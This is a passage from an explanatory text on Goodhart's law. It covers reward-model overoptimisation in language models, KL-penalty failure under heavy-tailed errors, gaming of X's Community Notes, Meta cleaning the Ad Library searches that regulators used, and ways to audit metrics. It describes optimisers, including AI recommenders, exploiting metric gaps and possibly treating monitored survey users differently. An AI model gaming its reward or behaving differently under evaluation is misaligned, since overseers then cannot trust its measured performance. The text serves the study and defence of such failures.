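When *k* is small, habit soon outweighs intrinsic taste. After each item, the user says only whether they would have liked a higher or lower number. The system moves the next recommendation in that direction by a step of *s*/*t*, and the candidate algorithms differ only in *s*. An algorithm's score is the sum over all rounds of 1/(0.00001 + gap²), where the gap is the distance between the recommendation and the user's current preference.

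The metric and the goal use the same formula, but the metric uses *k* = 50, while the real user has *k* = 5. After 50 rounds, the designers would expect intrinsic taste to account for half of what the user wants, but it accounts for only 9%.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 values of *s* from a wide distribution, and the correlation between metric and goal was 0.8. The algorithm with the best metric score, 61,099, had *s* = 0.19 and a goal value of 986. An algorithm with *s* = 0.31 would have had a goal value of 56,539, about 57 times as high. If metric and goal had been jointly normal, the algorithm with the best metric score out of 100,000 should have been about 3.5 standard deviations above average on the goal.

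Nobody gamed this metric. Its designers knew the user's intrinsic taste exactly and misjudged only how quickly the user would change. That mistake mattered little for most of the algorithms, so the correlation was high, but it mattered a great deal for the one that ranked first.

The size of the drop partly reflects the scoring formula, in which halving the gap roughly quadruples the score unless the gap is already tiny. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard the simulation as compelling evidence about real systems. The simulation's goal is also debatable, because it rewards a match with what the user currently wants, however they came to want it. A system that shapes people's tastes and then satisfies them therefore counts as a success. A goal based on intrinsic taste might rank the algorithms quite differently.

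### Systems that change the people they are measured on

Any test on past data has the same weakness as the recommender's metric. A platform usually tests a new ranking on records of people who used the old one. After the release, people's habits and sometimes their tastes adapt to the new ranking. Its real performance depends on how people behave once they have adapted, which the records don't show.

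Researchers call this performativity. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) compares ordinary training to a search for the best spot in a fixed landscape, and points out that performative effects move the landscape during the search. The effect can build up each time a company retrains its system on new data, or within a single period of training. The experiment on X may be a real example, because the algorithm lastingly changed whom people followed.

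El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that such feedback loops also produce heavy-tailed errors, which would make strong optimisation more dangerous. They call this speculative. Their theorems on errors that are independent of the goal would not apply, because these errors would probably depend on it.

Old records may contain little evidence of how malleable users are, but a platform can still score each candidate algorithm under several assumptions about malleability. In the simulation, the designers could have computed every score with *k* = 5, 20 and 50 and rejected any algorithm that did well at only one of these values. The algorithm with *s* = 0.19 would have failed at *k* = 5. The platform should then run its live trial long enough for habits to form, and one week is probably too short.

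### The 2022 curves for reward models

The best-known measurements of a turning point come from language models, in the 2022 paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI. Human judgements were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the goal. They used this model to label pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on the labels, and used the smaller models as metrics.

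They then optimised a language model against each metric in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the model writes *n* answers and the one with the highest score is kept. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself. They measured optimisation pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-*n* it equals ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the goal followed these curves:

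best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(*a* − *b* *d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*)

Here *a* describes the early gain and *b* describes how fast it erodes. The slope is zero at the turning point, which is *d* = *a*/(2*b*) for best-of-*n* and *d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1) for reinforcement learning.

The curves also imply that the goal returns to its starting level at twice the turning distance for best-of-*n* and at about 2.7 times the turning distance for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, *d* grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so a run that peaked at step 1,000 would have lost its whole gain by about step 2,700. If best-of-*n* peaked at 1,000 answers, it would take about 50 billion answers to lose its whole gain. These estimates extrapolate a long way from the fitted curves, but they suggest that training a system on a metric leaves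 much less room for error than using the metric to filter its output.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models became less reliable more slowly under optimization, while those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. With a language model five times as large, performance peaked at almost the same distance from the original model.

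KL divergence grew at such different rates under the two methods that it can't serve as a common scale of optimisation pressure. A platform that has found a safe limit for optimising a metric with one method therefore has to find a new limit when it switches to another.

The experiments used GPT-3-era models and no human judges. The results don't account for any gap between the answers human raters choose and what people want, so the true turning point could come earlier.

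*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It measured success by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to human ones. Correcting for answer length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

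In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked how the safe amount of optimisation grows with the amount of preference data. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the goal and trained much smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest goal value they could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This relationship still held approximately when about a third of the labels were wrong.

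In their theory, the gain over the original model is at most

σ√(2 × min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pC*)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the goal, *K* the KL divergence allowed, *C* the number of comparisons and *p* the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, more pressure can't raise this ceiling. If every answer is relevant, 500 times as many comparisons raise it by a little over a third. For best-of-*n*, ten times as much data supports a search among roughly three to ten times as many answers. The theory limits the gain but doesn't predict where the goal will start to fall.

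### Why a penalty on drift can fail

Developers often limit optimisation by subtracting from the reward a penalty for KL divergence, which measures how far the model has drifted from its original behaviour. A platform could similarly limit how far a new feed departs from the old one. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had the same effect on the goal as stopping training earlier.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a penalty on KL divergence can fail completely when errors have heavy tails. Suppose the chance of an error larger than *t* is 1/*t*³. A model could behave as before 99% of the time and give answers with errors above 1,000 the other 1%. Its average score would rise by at least 10, at a KL divergence of only 0.15. More extreme errors would let it make a similar gain with less drift. If it gave answers with errors above a million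 once in 100,000 times, the average would again rise by at least 10, but the KL divergence would be only 0.0003. If errors were normally distributed, a KL divergence of 0.0003 could raise the average by only about 0.02 standard deviations.

Kwa and colleagues call the result catastrophic because the score can rise without limit while the goal ends up no better than before training. Losing the whole gain is not by itself a severe failure. But if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal, weakening the penalty raises the goal without limit.

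Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. When they searched for text that would fool one of these models, using the best example 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13. Heavy tails are therefore unlikely to have caused Gao and colleagues' curves. Kwa and colleagues think the answers with the largest errors were also worse answers.

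They also give an example in which dependence alone undoes the benefit of selection. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every goal value, but only middling options have any error. As the selection threshold rises, middling options with large positive errors displace the excellent ones, and the gain disappears.

A platform can protect itself against heavy tails by capping how much any one post or user can contribute to the metric, but some extreme events matter. Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading program, which would no longer act to avoid huge losses if its rewards were capped. Similarly, a capped hostility index would give a post that sets off a riot no more weight than an ordinary nasty one, so the platform would have to track such posts separately.

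### When to stop

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a rule for when to stop optimizing a metric so that performance on the goal doesn't start to fall. They studied simulated agents in small artificial worlds, such as grids with a few dozen squares. They represent each way of behaving as a point in a space where the coordinates are how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The metric and the goal are directions in that space, and the angle θ between them measures how much they differ.

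Training first moves the agent straight in the metric's direction, which also raises the goal if θ is less than 90 degrees. Eventually the agent reaches a limit on what is possible, such as taking an action 100% of the time. It then has to move along that limit, which still raises the metric, but more slowly, and may lead away from the goal.

The rule is to stop once the metric's gain per unit of change in behaviour drops below sin θ times its initial rate, where θ is the assumed angle between the metric and the goal. If θ is 10 degrees, that means stopping when the rate falls below 17% of its initial value. The threshold is 50% for 30 degrees and 87% for 60 degrees. Past that point, at least one goal compatible with the assumed angle would get worse.

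In 19.3% of 30,400 results, the goal rose and then fell, and the early-stopping rule prevented every such fall. But the rule also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. In the other four fifths of results, there was no fall to prevent, so stopping early could only reduce the reward. The rule makes most sense where a fall would be very harmful or hard to reverse.

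To use the rule, a developer needs an upper bound on the angle θ. A bound that is too high only makes training stop too soon, but with one that is too low, the outcome can be as bad as with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle with an expensive measurement of the goal, such as expert judgement, and a platform could use the ground-truth survey. The developer also has to measure how much behaviour has changed, which is difficult in a large system. The proof also assumes a fixed environment, so it doesn't cover users whose tastes shift in ways the model leaves out.

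### Whether anyone can know the turning point in advance

Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can know whether optimising a metric further will help, stall or do harm. The outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the error, which is the difference between the metric and the goal. Developers can't know that distribution because they can't write down the goal as a formula, which is why they use a metric. For general-purpose AI, Maier and colleagues consider harm a plausible default, because the error can grow in every respect that the metric leaves out. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation.

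Ordinary data won't settle the matter. In the comparison of error types, the top 5% of options had average goal values of 0.94, 0.91 and 0.92. Even a platform that surveyed the goal for several hundred options would struggle to tell these apart, yet the error types lead to very different results when only the top one in a million is selected.

But a platform can learn about its goal without a formula for it. The town, for example, can ask residents whether they still resent each other. Karwowski and colleagues' rule requires only a bound on how far the metric and the goal disagree, and surveys can supply an estimate. Surveys, though, cover only what people have already tried, while strong optimisation leads to options that nobody has tried. Early stopping is therefore a safeguard within the surveyed range, but Maier and colleagues' objection holds beyond it.

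Their own proposal depends on similar knowledge. One limit they suggest is to stop optimisation early enough to leave a safety margin, but choosing a sensible margin requires some idea of where the danger begins.

There is also little evidence that harm is the default. Performance on the goal fell in about a fifth of Karwowski and colleagues' results, and the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked mostly light-tailed. But neither result transfers easily to a feed with millions of users who adapt to it, so a platform has little reason to be reassured by them.

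A platform can still look for the turning point by increasing the pressure in small steps and surveying the goal after each one, much as in the test for extremal failure. This may take it slightly past the turning point, which is acceptable only if it can undo each step. If it can't, it should stay well inside the range it has already surveyed.

It can also use the metric to draw up a shortlist and the survey to choose from it. With a correlation of 0.5 and normal errors, surveying the 20 highest scorers among 1,000 rules and picking the best gives an expected goal value of about 2.9, compared with 2.43 for the top scorer among a million. The 2.9 assumes a perfect survey, so the real value would be lower. The survey also helps when errors are heavy-tailed, because it can screen out a rule whose high score is almost entirely error.

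## Protecting a metric from people, firms and AI systems that game it

Even if a platform limits how hard it optimizes a metric, it can't limit how hard other people do. Before adopting a metric, it should ask who could gain from changing the number without advancing the goal. In this exercise, which Manheim calls pre-gaming, a team imagines how people would cheat, then changes the metric or attaches conditions to the reward before anyone has a reason to try.

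On the town forum, the builder who wants his scheme at the top of the page and the moderators who earn a bonus have an obvious reason to game the metric. The town may have one too if a national regulator judges forums by their share of report-free discussions, because the town then gains from a high share and also controls the server logs that the regulator relies on. An AI system that the town trains to raise the share can exploit unnoticed gaps in the metric without having any motive to do so.

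### How Community Notes infers agreement

The best-documented case of users gaming such a metric comes from Community Notes, X's fact-checking system. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This is a form of bridging, which *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) proposes as a way to counter engagement ranking, which rewards divisive content.

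The algorithm has to work out from the ratings alone who usually disagrees with whom. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe its core as a formula that predicts each rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

Viewpoints are positive or negative numbers that mostly follow political orientation. The algorithm fits all the values together so that the predictions come as close as possible to the real ratings, with a penalty for large values. A note typically needs a helpfulness above 0.40 to appear on X.

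Suppose the overall average is 0.17 and 100 equally generous people rate two notes. Ninety have a viewpoint of 0.5 and ten have a viewpoint of −0.5. Everyone in the large group finds note A helpful and no one in the small group does. Note B gets an average rating of 0.8 from both groups. A would win on average rating alone, by 0.9 to 0.8. But if the penalty is ignored, A's ratings fit a viewpoint of 1 and a helpfulness of only 0.33, since 0.17 + 0.33 + 0.5 = 1 for the large group and 0.17 + 0.33 − 0.5 = 0 for the small one. A's helpfulness would still be 0.33 if another thousand people from the large group rated it helpful. B's ratings fit a viewpoint of 0 and a helpfulness of 0.63, so X displays B.

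This system is harder to game than a simple vote, which fake accounts can win by numbers alone. It also publishes only a small share of the notes that volunteers write. Of the 1.85 million written by January 2025, 7.9% had qualified for display.

### Biased raters and fake agreement

The mistakes of X's Community Notes algorithm are hard to count because nobody knows how helpful each real note is. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, set the true helpfulness of each note, and ran X's published code on the simulated ratings.

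In a smaller test where every rater rated every note, the algorithm missed only about 1% of the helpful notes. Real volunteers rate far fewer notes. With a realistic pattern of ratings, 30–40% of helpful notes went unpublished in the mildest conditions, and more than 80% did when raters varied a lot in generosity, even though all the raters were honest.

Truong and colleagues then had some raters mark helpful notes as unhelpful. When about 12% of raters always did this, each acting alone, the algorithm published no helpful notes. X's code filters out people whose ratings match the algorithm's verdicts less than two thirds of the time. This filter caught most dishonest raters while they were fairly rare. But a check that depends on the metric's own output stops working once attackers can move that output, and above 12% the dishonest raters shifted the verdicts so far that they looked accurate.

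Raters who targeted only one side's notes had to make up about 20% of all raters to block all of that side's helpful notes, and the other side's notes were unaffected. When honest raters were polarised or chose which notes to rate by political side, as few as 5% could sometimes block 90% of the targeted notes. X could watch for a sudden fall in the number of notes published from one side, but it would need an independent way to tell which side a note is on, because the algorithm's estimates get worse under attack.

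X's data from June 2025 include about 1.15 million raters, so 12% would be nearly 140,000 accounts. A campaign that large would be hard to organise or hide. A small group that wants to change the outcome for one note is a more realistic threat, and Selvam and colleagues measured how much such a group could do.

The study used real ratings to estimate how many extra coordinated ratings would lift each note over the threshold. It looked at notes less than two weeks old, because X fixes a note's status after that. Among notes with below-median scores, up to 10.7% needed fewer than ten extra ratings. The figure was 7.0% under a narrower assumption about how different the coordinated accounts' viewpoints could appear. The attack works because the algorithm infers viewpoints from behaviour, so accounts controlled by one person can pass for people who disagree.

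So few ratings could not lift any of the notes with the lowest scores, which X classes as unhelpful. Many notes with middling scores may be accurate but unpopular with one side, so 10.7% is not the share of false notes that an attacker could publish. The test covered only the core formula. X separately looks for accounts that rate alike, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four helpful ratings from each side. A bad note that gets through also attracts new ratings, which may take it down. However, Selvam and colleagues used an approximate search for the attack needing the fewest ratings, so an attacker might need fewer than they found.

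X responded with what it calls population sample filtering. Volunteers can choose which notes to rate, which lets attackers concentrate on one note. X now recalculates each note's score using only ratings it requested, and blocks the note if this score differs too much from the original. If X asked a random 1% of eligible raters, an attacker would need about a hundred times as many accounts to get the same number into the sample. Selvam and colleagues estimate that manipulating one note costs roughly $30 without such a filter, so the new cost would be about $3,000, which would deter a prankster but not a government.

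Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes at X's parent company, and a fifth was an intern there. They had good reason to play down the weakness, so their figures for it are fairly credible. Outside researchers still need to test whether the remedy works as well as the team believes. The filter could also hold back good notes when the invited raters differ from the rest, and X already publishes few notes. Among the other remedies, stricter identity checks would shut out some honest volunteers, and a higher threshold would delay helpful notes while misleading posts spread.

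### Meta and the Japanese ad searches

A company can also game a metric that a regulator relies on. Reuters described a case in December 2025, in an investigation based on internal Meta documents and reprinted by Carrier Management. In 2024, regulators in Japan were upset by a flood of scam ads on Facebook and Instagram, including fake celebrity endorsements. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity. It estimated that universal verification would cost about $2 billion and could also reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%.

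The regulators had been checking Meta's progress by searching its Ad Library, a public database of ads on its platforms. A Meta document called this a "simple test". Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan were searching for, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. They found fewer than 100 such ads in the last week of the effort, and none in the last four days. A prominent legislator said publicly that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not impose the rule. Meta then used the tactic in other markets, including the United States, India and Brazil.

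Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, told Reuters that this was not misleading. He said Meta deleted the ads from its platforms as well as from the library, and that fewer scam ads in the library mean fewer on the platforms. He added that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% over the past year, and disputed that Meta had tried to stall or weaken regulation.

The deletions presumably saved some people in Japan from losing their savings, but they also made the regulators' test useless as a measure of all scam ads. Suppose 10,000 scam ads are running in a country and the regulators' searches would find 500 of them. If a company deletes those 500, the number found falls by 100% but the total falls by only 5%. Stone's inference from the library to the platform works only for searches whose results nobody has targeted for deletion. The documents also describe the aim as making problematic content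 "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists", which is different from reducing fraud.

Meta made two other changes to the library. It set searches to show only active ads by default, which hid past scams without removing any current ones. It also reran its fraud checks on every ad that appeared in a search, which removed scams, but only those that appeared in someone's search. The 50% fall in user reports is better evidence of progress because it doesn't depend on the cleaned search results, but it is Meta's own figure and doesn't show what happened in Japan.

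Taiwan took a different approach and required platforms to verify all advertisers. Its government reports that investment scam ads fell by 96%, though it also introduced its own scanning system and a portal for public complaints. In Meta's tests, verification alone immediately cut scam ads by up to 29% in the places that required it. According to Meta's documents, its system then showed many of the blocked ads more often in other countries. A fall in a national count of scam ads can therefore be real while part of the harm moves abroad, where a regulator who looks only at that count won't see it.

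### Four defences and what they cost

Manheim discusses secrecy, randomisation, choosing the measure afterwards and diversification as defences against gaming. Each would have changed the Japanese test in a different way.

Secrecy works best for a measure that an evaluator uses once and then replaces, as schools do with exam questions. Secrecy would have been difficult in Japan, because the regulators typed their searches into a database that Meta runs. It also fails when the evaluators are judged by the results, since they then have a reason to leak the details. People who know neither the measure nor the goal won't be motivated by either.

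The larger drawback of a secret metric is that outsiders can't check it. X publishes the code for Community Notes and releases the ratings after 48 hours, which helps attackers prepare. But Truong and colleagues at Indiana University could test the system only because of that openness, and they studied X because Meta and TikTok did not provide access to their data or algorithms. Selvam and colleagues also relied on the public data. A platform that hid everything would make attacks harder but lose the people most likely to report a weakness.

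An evaluator can choose at random among several known measures, so that people can't predict which one it will use. A regulator could prepare ten lists of search terms and draw one at random for each inspection. A company that had removed scam ads from the results for only one list would have a one in ten chance of passing. To be sure of passing, it would have to clean up the results for all ten, which would remove most scam ads if the lists covered most of them. The random sample on X works in a similar way. However, randomly drawn weights fit the goal less well than carefully chosen ones, and Manheim warns that the uncertainty may lead people to make less effort. But an evaluator can learn how each measure affects behaviour by randomly assigning different measures to different groups and comparing the results.

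*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) recommends diversification, or using several metrics together, partly because several metrics are harder to game at once than one. It also describes English hospitals that had a target for waiting times in emergency departments. According to official figures, hospitals saw 90% of patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey said they had been seen in that time. The survey was useful because hospitals could change their own records more easily than they could change what patients remembered.

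More metrics don't help if people can exploit them all in the same way. Manheim's example is a school that tests more subjects while pupils cheat on every test. Suppose an evaluator averages five metrics with equally large errors. If the errors are independent, averaging cuts the error variance to a fifth of a single metric's. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls only to 84%. A regulator who combined ad searches with user reports would still rely on two numbers that Meta holds. Fraud losses reported by banks would be a better addition, even if they matched the problem less closely. Adding metrics also makes the system more complex, since somebody has to work out how people could game each new one, and the people it covers may no longer know what to aim for.

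An evaluator can also choose the measure after everyone has acted. The town might publish five candidate metrics in January and have an outside panel drop any that people had gamed by December. People have less reason to game a metric if they know it won't count once gamed. But the panel could abuse its discretion, and a company that did badly will suspect the panel of doing so. Announcing the procedure in advance and drawing the final weights by lot both reduce this suspicion. Feedback also arrives late, which weakens the incentive. The method can work for an annual audit or bonus, but not for a feed that has to rank a post within seconds.

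### Giving a manipulable score less weight

All four defences try to make gaming harder, but a platform can also make it less worthwhile. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ in what they would do without a reward and in how easily they can inflate their scores. As the stakes rise, people who are better at gaming gain a larger advantage, so scores reflect more of that skill and less of what the evaluator wanted to know. Information is lost because some people inflate their scores more than others; if everyone did so by the same amount, the evaluator could subtract it.

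The same economists calculate how an evaluator should respond in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019). Suppose a platform gives posts more reach if they score well for civility. It wants each author's reach to match how civil they would be anyway, and it sets a weight *w* on the score. Authors inflate their scores by *w* times their gaming ability. In the simplest case, natural civility and gaming ability are unrelated and both have a variance of 1. After the platform subtracts the average inflation, its average squared error is

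(1 − *w*)² + *w*⁴.

The first term is the cost of using the score too little, and the second is the damage from gaming.

| Weight on the score | Share of the variation in scores that is genuine | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 74% | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 68% | 0.32 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 |

A platform that studies old posts, from before anyone had a reason to game the civility score, will choose a weight of 1. Authors then inflate their scores so much that the platform does no better than if it had ignored civility. When it re-estimates the weight from the new data, it gets 0.5. Gaming falls, so the next estimate is 0.8, then 0.61, and the weight settles at 0.68. Most analysts would stop there, because the weight exactly matches how informative the scores are.

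The best weight is 0.59, where the error is about 9% smaller than at 0.68. Moving slightly below 0.68 barely reduces accuracy, because 0.68 makes the best use of the data the platform already has. But lowering the weight reduces gaming straight away, which improves the data.

The platform then has to keep the weight at 0.59. The weight that best fits new data will be 0.74, so an analyst, or a system that retrains itself every week, will keep proposing an increase. If the platform raises the weight, gaming increases again. Frankel and Kartik point out that competition makes this restraint harder, because a single bank that underused credit data would lose out to its rivals. In such a market, keeping the lower weight might require a regulator or an agreement between firms.

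The result depends on gaming being pure waste, but *Stakes and Signals*, a working paper on school testing in Brazil, suggests that it sometimes isn't. It compares similar students who took the same test either as a low-stakes check on schools or as a high-stakes entrance exam for top universities. With higher stakes, the score gap between rich and poor students widened, probably because richer families paid for preparation, but the scores predicted students' later performance at university better. Preparation may have taught students something useful, or students who prepare may also work harder at university.

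The same could happen with civility scores, depending on whether the platform wants polite discussions or less hostility between people. If it wants less hostility, it should survey the authors who changed their style before it lowers the weight.

### Giving every version its worst score

The last defence closes a gap in safety audits. Under laws such as the UK's Online Safety Act and the EU's Digital Services Act, regulators increasingly treat numerical scores as evidence that a platform complies. For example, a classifier might score each recommended item for harm, and the platform might pass if the average score stays below a limit. But the classifier may give the same harmful video a very different score if the platform changes its caption or thumbnail.

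*Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) proposes a repair called the semantic envelope. The auditor publishes a list of classes, each containing versions that count as equivalent, and gives every version the highest harm score in its class. Switching versions within a class no longer changes the score, so the platform can improve it only by changing how much of each kind of content it shows.

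Their worked example has four harmless items and three harmful ones, each with an ordinary and an altered version.

| Item | Ordinary version | Altered version | Both versions after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful item 1 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Harmful item 2 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Harmful item 3 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| Harmless items | 0.05 to 0.14 | none | unchanged |

Suppose the limit on the average score, which Burnat and Davidson call the budget, is 0.20. After the repair, every harmful item scores at least 0.85. If a share *h* of what the platform shows is harmful, the average score is at least 0.85 × *h*, so *h* can be at most 0.20/0.85, or about 23.5%. The auditor can certify this limit on harmful exposure whatever strategy the platform follows.

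With direct scoring, a harmful version can score as low as 0.10. The same calculation then gives a ceiling of 0.20/0.10 = 2, or 200%, which guarantees nothing. The platform can show only harmful content and still pass with an average score of 0.15.

Burnat and Davidson also calculated what a platform would show to maximize engagement within the budget. All of it was harmful under direct scoring, compared with 7.4% after the repair. That share is well below the ceiling because harmless content also uses some of the budget. The platform filled most of the feed with the most engaging harmless item, which scored 0.14, and used the remaining budget on harmful content. Its engagement score fell from 0.82 to 0.67, so a real platform would have reason to resist the change. Across 500 randomly generated catalogues, harmful exposure averaged 100% under direct scoring and 11.6% after the repair.

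Nobody at the platform has to plan the switch between versions. If engineers tell a recommender to maximise engagement while keeping the audit score under 0.20, it will select the low-scoring versions because they fit that instruction best. Managers may believe that their feed has become safer. An auditor therefore can't rely on the absence of bad intentions. The repair doesn't depend on the platform's intentions, because the ceiling holds for any mix of the listed items.

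The ceiling depends on the classifier recognising at least one version of every harmful item. If every version of some item scores 0.05 or less, the ceiling becomes at least 0.20/0.05 = 4, which is useless. Burnat and Davidson recommend publishing the highest score in each harmful class and leaving poorly detected classes out of the certificate until the classifier improves.

Labelling mistakes can also undermine the audit. If reviewers wrongly mark one harmful version as harmless, the platform can show that version to everyone. High average agreement among reviewers doesn't prevent this, because the platform can concentrate on the few cases they got wrong. The auditor has to check each version or add a margin for the worst case. It also has to group versions carefully, because a news report that quotes a threat will get the threat's score if both are in the same class.

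The repair doesn't cover new versions outside the published list, which matters more now that a language model can rewrite a post thousands of times. It also doesn't stop users from manipulating the feed, harmful content from moving to another platform, or companies from lobbying over which versions count as equivalent. Burnat and Davidson tested it only on synthetic scores, so how well classifiers cover real harmful content is still unknown.

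It would not have helped the Japanese regulators either, because Meta changed which ads their searches found, not how those ads scored. The regulators would have needed a sample that Meta could not predict, such as the ads shown on the phones of a few thousand randomly chosen volunteers.

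## Checking whether a metric still tracks its goal

A metric can stop tracking its goal even when nobody is gaming it. New slang can confuse a hostility classifier, an election can change what people argue about, and the ranking itself can change who stays on the platform. Somebody has to keep comparing the metric with a ground-truth check, and much of that work has to happen before anyone uses the metric to steer anything.

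### Before the metric goes live

A platform that plans to rank its feed by the hostility index should first state its goal in terms that a later measurement could contradict. "Healthier conversation" is too vague. "Members of each community resent their political opponents less than they did in January" is better, because a survey could show that it is false. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, a 2026 essay by Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco in *Issues in Science and Technology*, recommends settling who might be harmed, what evidence would show failure, and who is entitled to raise the question.

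The platform then chooses a ground-truth check that it never uses in training and whose errors differ from the metric's. The survey of users' feelings qualifies, but a second classifier that reads the same posts does not, because the same sarcasm could fool both. The essay uses the Hubble telescope as an example. Before its 1990 launch, NASA's contractor tested the mirror with miscalibrated instruments that showed the shape as correct. Nobody made an effective independent cross-check, and the telescope sent back blurred images.

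The check also has to measure how the system behaves in ordinary operation. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran during them. A ranking system that can detect which users are on the survey panel could learn to treat them differently, even if nobody intends it to.

Next, the platform records the correlation between the index and the survey answers before anyone optimises the index. It might calculate this across communities, comparing each one's average index with the average survey answer of 20 members. The platform needs this baseline to tell whether the correlation later declines, for example from 0.8 to 0.6 after a year.

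The platform should also record the slope, meaning how much surveyed hostility changes with each point of the index. If the feed calms the worst communities and halves the spread of the index, the correlation between the two drops from 0.8 to 0.55 even though the slope stays the same. A falling correlation with a steady slope can therefore result from the feed's success in calming those communities.

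A comparison group helps to explain any decline in the correlation. The platform picks some communities at random and leaves the index out of their ranking. If the correlation falls everywhere, events or language have probably changed. If it falls only where the feed uses the index, optimisation is the likelier cause. The comparison communities miss out on any benefit of the new ranking. They are also still exposed to some of its effects, because people who write for the whole platform adapt to the main feed and some of their posts reach these communities. Gaming can therefore lower the correlation in both groups.

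The audit interval should depend on how much has changed as well as on the calendar. A feed that retrains every week goes through 13 rounds of optimisation between quarterly audits. The platform could audit every quarter, and again after any large change to the weights.

Finally, it decides in advance which results will stop or replace the metric. For example, it might restore the last ranking that passed if the correlation has fallen significantly and is below 0.6, and drop the index after two failed audits in a row. Otherwise, managers who have watched a number improve for a year will find reasons to discount one bad survey. The essay describes a similar practice in US guidance on AI medical devices, which requires a plan stating beforehand how a device may change and how each change will be validated.

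### How many cases an audit needs

Correlations vary from sample to sample, so a small audit can miss a real decline. The usual way to calculate the necessary size is Fisher's *z*, which converts a correlation *r* into

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)).

The standard error of *z* is about 1/√(*n* − 3) for *n* cases, whatever the correlation. A correlation of 0.8 becomes 1.099 and one of 0.6 becomes 0.693, a difference of 0.405. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, the audits need a difference of about 2.80 standard errors (1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for the power). The standard error of the difference between two independent audits of equal size is √(2/(*n* − 3)), which gives

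*n* = 3 + 2 × (2.80/difference in *z*)².

For a fall from 0.8 to 0.6, that is 99 cases in each audit.

| Fall in correlation | Difference in *z* | Cases in each audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 0.4 | 0.675 | 38 |
| 0.8 to 0.6 | 0.405 | 99 |
| 0.8 to 0.7 | 0.231 | 297 |
| 0.8 to 0.75 | 0.126 | 998 |
| 0.5 to 0.3 | 0.240 | 277 |

To detect a fall in the correlation half as large, the platform needs roughly three times as many cases. It also needs more cases when the metric is weak to begin with. If the correlation starts at 0.5, detecting a fall of 0.2 takes 277 cases.

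An audit of 99 communities, with 20 survey answers from each, requires 1,980 answers. The platform can save money by making the first audit large, because every later audit is compared with it. If the first audit covers 500 communities, later ones need only 56 communities each to detect the same fall from 0.8 to 0.6.

These numbers are minimums. The formula assumes independent cases and roughly normal data, but communities arguing about the same scandal are not independent, and heavy-tailed errors make correlations less stable. Even when the assumptions hold, an audit of this size misses one real fall in five, and about one audit in 40 shows a significant fall when nothing has changed. The platform should quickly repeat a failed audit with new respondents before discarding the metric.

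### Failure among the top scorers

An audit of the average case can miss a failure in the cases that matter most. Suppose a platform scores posts for civility, and the scores correlate at 0.8 with readers' survey ratings of the posts. People then learn to game the score until the top-scoring 1% of posts, which the feed promotes most, are no better than the average post. The correlation across all posts falls only to about 0.758.

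The platform would need roughly 1,400 posts in each audit to detect that fall, and a random sample of 99 would include, on average, only one post from the top 1%. But ten posts drawn from the top 1% would be enough to reveal the problem. If the metric still tracked its goal, their average rating would be about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean. Now it would be near the mean, and the average from a sample of ten would rarely be off by more than 0.6 standard deviations.

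An audit needs a random sample of all posts and a separate sample of the posts the feed promotes. For the promoted posts, the platform should compare the average rating with the level it expected at launch. The correlation between their metric scores and ratings is a poor guide, because it is low among high-scoring posts even when the metric works.

### Warning signs between audits

Surveys are slow, so the platform also needs signals it can monitor daily. Issues in Science and Technology names several, which also apply to the town forum.

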